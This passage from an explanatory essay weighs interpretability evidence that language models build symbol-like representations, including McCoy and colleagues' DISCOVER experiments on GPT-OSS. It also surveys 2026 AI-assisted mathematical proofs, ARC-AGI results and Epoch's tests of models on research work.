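1. The researchers choose a set of roles. For the list Q M Z C, they might describe M as "second from the left", as "third from the right" or by both positions at once.
2. They train the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* so that the formula's output comes as close as possible to the network's own vector for each input.
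3. They put the formula's vector in place of the network's own and let the rest of the network finish the task. The score is the share of test inputs for which the whole output is correct.

The researchers first tried DISCOVER on small networks that they had trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. When the roles recorded each letter's position from both ends, average accuracy after the substitution was at least 97.3% for every task and type of network. A formula that gave all letters the same role, and so recorded the letters but not their order, did badly. It did much better for networks that had learned to put letters in alphabetical order, because the original order doesn't matter in that task.

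They then applied DISCOVER to the full-stop vectors of the seven language models, which include versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. For simple sentences, the separate networks could still reconstruct every sentence from the formula's vectors. For more complex sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar. But these tests have the weakness described at the start, because the language models themselves did not have to use the vectors.

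A more demanding experiment used only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on tasks from four domains.

| Domain | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Logic | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Code | Add Q to the start of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Language | Make "The spy helped the poet" passive | The poet was helped by the spy. |

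The three language tasks were making sentences passive, changing their tense and turning them into questions. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for every token of the problem, in all 25 layers, with vectors from the formula. The best version used roles specific to each task, such as "subject noun", and assumed that each token's vector also contains information about all the earlier tokens. With that version's vectors, GPT-OSS did almost as well as with its own. The largest drop in average accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

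This result is much stronger than reading information out, because GPT-OSS had to produce its answers from the new vectors. It shows that the formula preserves nearly everything the model needs for these tasks, but not how the model solves them. The formula adds up a separate contribution from each token, so it can record that 6 and 3 are the numbers to multiply, but it doesn't multiply them. GPT-OSS has to do that itself, and it might well use a bag of heuristics. A model can therefore have symbol-like representations and still calculate with heuristics.

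### Moving an adjective

If a vector is a sum of word and role pairs, a researcher should be able to subtract one pair and add another. To change the last letter of the list Q M Z to U, for example, the researcher would compute

*E*(Q M Z) − *E*(Z in third place) + *E*(U in third place)

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. On average, the edits produced the expected answer 90.3% of the time.

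The most informative edits changed a word's role while keeping the word. In one example, the model had to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" in the present tense. The researchers subtracted "polite" as the object's adjective and added it as the subject's adjective. GPT-OSS then wrote about polite economists stopping tourists. Edits that moved an adjective succeeded 98.0% of the time. Edits that moved a whole prepositional phrase, which requires changing many pairs, succeeded 89.2% of the time.

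Such an edit might work by changing a word's place in the line, with no regard to grammar. To check this, the researchers compared two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, they wanted to move "popular" from the fifth word to just before "librarian". The distance is the same, but the grammatical change differs. If the edits changed only word order, the edit for one sentence should also work in the other. For this pair, the edits almost always worked in the sentence they were made for and almost never when exchanged. With relative clauses the difference was smaller, and exchanged edits worked up to 61% of the time. So the model's representations reflect grammar, though word order also seems to play a large part in some sentences.

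The edits also showed that information about structure is spread across the sentence. Replacing one word with another usually worked even when the researchers changed only the vectors at that word's position. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless they also changed the vectors of other words.

### Words in positions the formula has not met

A formula can fit well without showing that the network has reusable parts. The network might have one unrelated vector for "doctor as subject" and another for "doctor as object". With enough freedom, DISCOVER could learn each pairing of word and role separately and still score well.

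McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when they trained DISCOVER. It might learn "doctor" only as an object, for example, and then have to predict the network's vector for a sentence with "doctor" as the subject. This should be possible only if the network combines words and roles in a regular way. If it doesn't, DISCOVER can at best work out which words are left over and guess where they go. With *n* missing pairs, the chance of guessing correctly is

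1 / *n*!

or 50% for two pairs and about 17% for three.

DISCOVER did substantially better than this for nearly all the networks. The researchers also tested it on two networks whose structure they had chosen. One combined fillers and roles by the formula, and the other assigned each pair an unrelated random vector. DISCOVER fitted both well on the pairs it had learned, but it could predict new pairs only for the network that used the formula. This control makes the result for the language models much more convincing.

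Arithmetic was the exception among the GPT-OSS tasks. In the runs that the researchers used to tune the method, accuracy with two missing pairs was 43% on arithmetic, below the 50% that guessing could achieve, and at least 94% on every other task. GPT-OSS may represent numbers less regularly than words, which would fit the evidence for heuristics. But DISCOVER also had few examples to learn from, because there are only ten digits and the researchers left out several for each position.

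These pairs were new to DISCOVER but may have been in GPT-OSS's training data, so the test shows that the model represents familiar combinations in a regular way, not that it can handle new ones. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often fail on new combinations, as Kim and Linzen's networks did when "hedgehog" first appeared as an object.

They offer a possible explanation using an older model, word2vec, which stores one vector for each word. Its vectors are famous for an approximate regularity:

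king − man + woman ≈ queen

But word2vec is a lookup table. If "queen" had never appeared in its training text, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place. A transformer may likewise develop regular representations only for the combinations in its training data. Vegner and colleagues describe another possibility, in which one part of a network has systematic representations but a later part can't use them systematically. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by inserting the vector that the formula predicts for a new combination. If the network then answered correctly, the problem would be in forming the representation, and if it still failed, the problem would be in the later steps.

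### Can any network match any algorithm?

All this evidence depends on a mapping between the network's numbers and the parts of a hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a mapping of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. Roughly, they assumed that different inputs produce different vectors at the layer being examined, and that the later layers can produce every possible answer from some vector.

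To see why, imagine a network that has memorised that Dallas goes with Austin and Oakland with Sacramento, but doesn't represent states. A flexible mapping can still label the vector for Dallas "Texas". When we change the label to "California", the mapping has to turn it back into a vector, and it can produce one that makes the later layers output "Sacramento". The interchange intervention succeeds, but the knowledge of which city is in which state was in the mapping, not the network.

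Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". With a flexible mapping, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights.

Researchers can avoid this problem by allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones, which can't match everything to everything. But this assumes that networks encode information linearly, and they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on numbers as part of the evidence for other kinds of encoding. Researchers may therefore miss real structure if they restrict the mappings too much, or find structure that isn't there if they restrict them too little, and there is no agreed way to decide how strict to be.

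This is a serious objection to any study that adjusts a flexible mapping until its interventions succeed. It has less force against the two main results here. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their features before they measured the effects of changing them. McCoy and colleagues trained DISCOVER to reproduce the network's vectors, not to make the edits work, and their formula is simple enough that it could have failed to fit those vectors. On the letter tasks, a version with 729 roles, which described each letter by its two neighbours, did worse than a version with 21 roles based on position. The formula could also predict missing pairs, which is further evidence that the structure is in the network.

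In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, simpler mappings were enough to reach perfect accuracy as training went on. Researchers could therefore use an untrained copy of the network as a control and apply the same mapping method to both. If a simple mapping works only for the trained network, training has probably produced the structure.

### Failures that a good approximation can miss

Average accuracy can also hide differences in which problems the model solves. McCoy and colleagues counted how often GPT-OSS answered correctly with the formula's vectors, not how often it gave the same answer as with its own vectors. With its own vectors, it solved 76% of the logic problems. If it also solved 76% with the formula's vectors but made its errors on different problems, it could be right both times on as few as 52% of the problems. The formula would then be a poor guide to which problems the model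 gets wrong. Comparing the two sets of answers problem by problem would show whether this happened.

A formula that approximates a network may also stop fitting on unfamiliar inputs. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in networks that approximate a task. They trained a network with twelve hidden units to trace a circle of radius 1, and it drew a twelve-cornered polygon whose radius was wrong by up to 0.08. Such an approximation can look good within the range of the data it was fitted to, but its errors grow outside that range. DISCOVER's sentences came from fixed grammars, and the failures that matter most to users may occur on inputs that no such grammar produces.

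McCoy and colleagues acknowledge several limits of this kind. A simple program could solve all of their tasks perfectly, whereas most uses of language also require judgements that no known program makes well. The researchers had to guess the right roles in advance. A good fit shows that the chosen roles include the information the network uses, but they may include more, so DISCOVER doesn't identify the network's exact scheme. It also doesn't explain how the network builds its vectors, how later layers process them or how they develop during training.

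### Symbols, or something close to them

If networks contain symbolic structure, Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers can say that the networks merely implement a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues reject this and defend a position that Smolensky calls limitivism. On this view, networks become more like symbol systems as conditions near an ideal, such as unlimited training or precision, but real networks are only approximately symbolic. Symbols are then necessary but not sufficient to explain what a network does.

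Part of their evidence is that the edits to GPT-OSS worked only 90.3% of the time. This is weak support, because the failures could come from errors in the formula rather than from the model. A surprising result with the full-stop vectors is more helpful. The separate networks had been trained only on real vectors, but they reconstructed more of the complicated sentences correctly from the formula's imitations of GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors (96%) than from the vectors themselves (71%). McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors have a symbolic structure with noise added, and that the formula removes the noise.

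That seems right for reconstructing sentences. But the model may use the supposed noise for something else, such as predicting the topic of the next sentence. If so, the departures from symbolic structure are part of how the model works, which would favour limitivism over mere implementation. Researchers could test whether the model uses this noise by removing it from GPT-OSS while it reads ordinary text and checking whether its predictions get worse.

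### How complete an account is possible

These studies explain small parts of what a model does. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the Dallas study, aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

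Even so, the need to look inside the network is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Not everyone is pessimistic about full explanations. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the networks are less tangled than they look. A well-known neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks it responds to a V shape that both share. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* also reports that after ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

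Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and others are sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, knowing what each one responds to would not explain how thousands of them combine facts.

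Hilton's estimate matters more for some claims than for others. Replacing Texas with California changed Claude's answer, which is good evidence of two-step reasoning even if we know little about the rest of the model. But to show that Claude always reasons this way about cities and states, we would need evidence from many more questions, especially since the map for Dallas already included a shortcut.

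## Weighing new mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles

A large language model may have been trained on the answer to almost any published test question, but not on a proof that nobody had written. In 2026, AI systems produced many such proofs. The networks may have recalled the parts of these proofs from their training, but compositional reasoning doesn't require new parts. It is harder to tell what combined the parts, because some of these systems included thousands of agents, web access, proof checkers and expert users, any of which could have contributed.

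### Number theory for a geometry problem

The easiest result to attribute dates from May 2026. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a square grid. An OpenAI model found one that does. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Will Sawin put the gain at about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. This compounds to about 10% after ten doublings, whereas Erdős had conjectured that virtually no such gain was possible. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, not geometry.

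OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor "scaffolded to search through proof strategies". External mathematicians checked the proof. This is strong evidence that a trained network can combine ideas from separate fields when it can write out its steps. But OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, so the result doesn't show how often it makes such connections.

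Scaffolding does not have to supply mathematical ideas. OpenAI published the prompt behind one of its proofs, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that most of it was meant to make the model put in enough effort. The prompt instructed the model to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents, which can also catch each other's mistakes.

### Ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can, if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. In their solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches. It shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite.

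OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the winning group had about 10,000 agents, all running an unreleased model. The agents could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the work on this problem used about 130 billion tokens.

Blind search can't explain the result, so the network must have proposed steps far better than chance. If every step of a proof offered ten choices and every token were a complete attempt, 130 billion tokens would be enough to try all the possibilities for only eleven steps.

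OpenAI's staff contributed too, by assigning some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. They also set easier problems, including one on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. After nearly 100 agents had solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The staff directed where the agents looked, but the ideas that Codex passed on came from the agents.

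People disagree about a further human contribution. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already proved a similar result for the Euler equations with an outside force. They used Anthropic's models and built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that this approach repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow and uses the existing flow to amplify each one.

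Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning the pair were using a specific method on a related problem, Scientific American reports. OpenAI denies this. It acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort, but says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It also can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute matters a great deal for credit but less for composition, because even a leaked method for the Euler equations would not have been a proof for Navier–Stokes.

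After the agents had found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean, a proof-checking language. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that three researchers later argued that this version doesn't correspond to the written proof. Even if they are right, the Lean proof establishes the theorem. But in that case Astra did some of the mathematics while translating, and the check doesn't cover the agents' written proof.

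This result belongs mainly to the written-steps setting, one of the three described at the start. The agents could run code, so programs may have done some of the calculations. OpenAI could test how much the other parts of the system mattered by giving the same model the same problem with fewer agents, without the web, or without the ideas its staff passed on.

### A proof found before its check

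In October, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus sharply at particular moments, as sunlight does at the bottom of a swimming pool. Roughly, the conjecture is that such focusing can't last, so it is much weaker at a typical moment. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The model's proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle in every direction.

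OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, according to a Chinese news report by Yang Liang (2026), *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs*. The model therefore had a complete argument before Lean certified it, whereas AlphaProof relies on Lean to check its proof steps. The key step was a new auxiliary equation, so the model had to construct something the problem didn't mention, which is more than choosing among known theorems. This is good evidence of composition through written steps, although the dates don't show how many attempts the model made or which tools it used.

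OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and announces a second result that bears on the theory of transformers, a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis says that the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be made true grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers had assumed it. The limits on a single forward pass rest on other unproved assumptions, such as that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Those assumptions may well be true, but the fact that most experts believe them is now somewhat weaker evidence that they are.

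### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This would limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

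Volunteers verified Alpöge's proof within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes their checks. Two tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

An expert and a checker both contributed much more in this case. Alpöge guided Claude for months, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that Claude's share of the work grew over time, but it doesn't show who had the main ideas.

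The checker was probably indispensable. A network that makes an undetected error in one line in a million has about a 4 in 100 million chance of writing 17 million correct lines. If Lean reports each error and the network corrects it, the chance is much higher. Lean also has commands that fill in routine steps automatically, which is explicit symbolic inference. The proof therefore belongs partly to the setting where a network writes out its steps and partly to the setting where it uses an outside engine.

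Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the system's proof appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of links between number theory and other fields. Joining so many results is impressive composition, even though it is less clear which part of the system joined them.

An earlier result is easier to attribute to Claude because the human input was mostly encouragement. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and in August Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the bound to 67.2%. Claude tried about 650 ideas that failed, used about 60 subordinate agents and ran 2,400 commands.

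### Counting the failures

One spectacular proof is weak evidence of a model's reliability, because developers choose which results to announce. OpenAI's release of 6 October is more useful, since we know roughly how many problems its model attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems with results out of about 4,000. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all those attempted. Other results covered special cases.

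The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so these results did not come from 10,000-agent swarms. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others were general proofs. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, and 42% had complete Lean certificates.

A 6% success rate on open research problems is more impressive than the same score on a school test. It also shows that the ability is far from uniform. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance went into the others.

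Some of the proofs clearly extend human work. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses one that goes beyond a 2016 theorem by the same author, using techniques that specialists in other fields probably already knew. We'd expect this from compositional reasoning, and mathematicians often make progress this way.

A problem's fame is a poor guide to how many steps its solution needs. One of the October proofs ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that would disrupt the expected pattern of the primes. Number theorists had tried to do this for decades. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by early November, people working with AI models had cut the proof to as little as three pages. The hard part was apparently finding the right combination of ideas, rather than completing a very long argument.

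### Puzzles designed to defeat memorisation

Specialist knowledge helps in solving open problems in mathematics, and language models have a lot of it. The computer scientist François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to need as little of it as possible. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, each first grid contains three shapes, and each second grid contains only the largest, repainted in the colour of the smallest. The solver already knows about size and colour but has to discover how this puzzle combines them.

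Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can make a system skilled at any fixed task by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge. A high score then mostly reflects that practice or knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks, and limited his test puzzles to basic concepts such as objects, counting and symmetry.

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the pairs of grids with small game-like environments. The solver gets no instructions, so it has to work out the controls and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People could solve every environment.

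| Test | Earlier score | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (grids) | OpenAI's o3, May 2025: 3% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Leading models, March 2026: under 1% | Claude Fable 5.2: 79%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% |

The early scores come from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz collected the November scores in two commentaries on the new models.

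The setup is the software between the model and the game. It can determine how the model sees each screen, how many earlier moves stay in its context and whether it can keep notes. Changing the setup raised Astra's score by almost 30 points, with no change to the trained network. If the adapted setup only preserved what the model had already worked out, the standard score understated the model's ability, much as people do worse at long sums without paper. If it supplied strategies for exploring the games, some of the credit belongs to the engineers. Testers could find out which happened by adding the setup's features one at a time and by trying it on games its designers had not seen.

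Even the standard scores are strong evidence against simple recall, but it is less clear how far the ability extends. Developers can train a model on thousands of similar games, much as Lake and Baroni trained their network on thousands of small languages. The model might then combine familiar kinds of rules very well but fail when a game needs a new kind. High scores don't refute Chollet's argument, which predicts that practice can raise scores in this way.

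They do show that trained networks can solve such puzzles. Chollet's standard for general intelligence is more demanding than any single test. In December 2024, he wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, how a system does on new tests matters more than a perfect score on an existing one.

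### Ordinary research work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. When graded by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

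In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. These are serious weaknesses, but only some of them concern composition. A model can compose the existing ideas it reuses, and it can write a report that combines its sources correctly but emphasises the wrong result.

The contrast with mathematics may come largely from how easily a system can recognise a good answer. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts with a perfect checker produce a usable answer 99.4% of the time. If nobody can tell good attempts from bad ones, choosing one at random still succeeds only 5% of the time. Lean can reject a faulty proof, but no comparable program can reject a report that misses the main point. A model that rates its own work above better work can't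 do this checking either.

Researchers could test this explanation by having a model write many versions of one of Epoch's reports and letting an expert pick the best. If the best version met Epoch's standard, judgment would be the main obstacle. If none did, the model would lack something else the task requires.

### Which predictions failed

Forecasts about mathematics were badly wrong. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and a panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). But these forecasts were about timing, and someone who believed that networks reason could have made them.

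*The Illusion of Thinking* suggested that reasoning models were nearing fundamental barriers. That suggestion has also held up poorly, because newer models were writing long, original proofs a year later. *GSM-Symbolic* hypothesized that models only replicate reasoning steps from their training data. This is harder to refute, because each step of a new proof may resemble something in the training text. But a network that selects familiar steps and arranges them into a valid argument nobody had made before is composing those steps.

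Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, long-standing critics of language models, acknowledged that an earlier achievement, winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was difficult. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes their remark that even very successful mathematicians may list such a medal on their CVs for life. Marcus argues more broadly that recent progress depends on symbolic components. The Riemann proof supports this to some extent, since Lean was probably essential. The unit-distance proof is a good counterexample, because a general-purpose model found it and people checked it.

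Melanie Mitchell's call for independent replication still applies, since most of these proofs come from developers that chose the problems and ran the systems. One valid, well-documented success is enough to show that a network can sometimes compose ideas in a new way, but showing how reliably it does so requires the controls she recommends.

Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Epoch's results are some evidence for this, and the ARC scores are some evidence against it, because the games require no advanced mathematics.

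Other criticism is about the purpose of mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible to people and give them insight. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard has said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This lack of understanding is a good reason for mathematicians to be dissatisfied, but it isn't evidence that the system failed to reason, because a valid argument can combine thousands of results correctly before anyone understands it.
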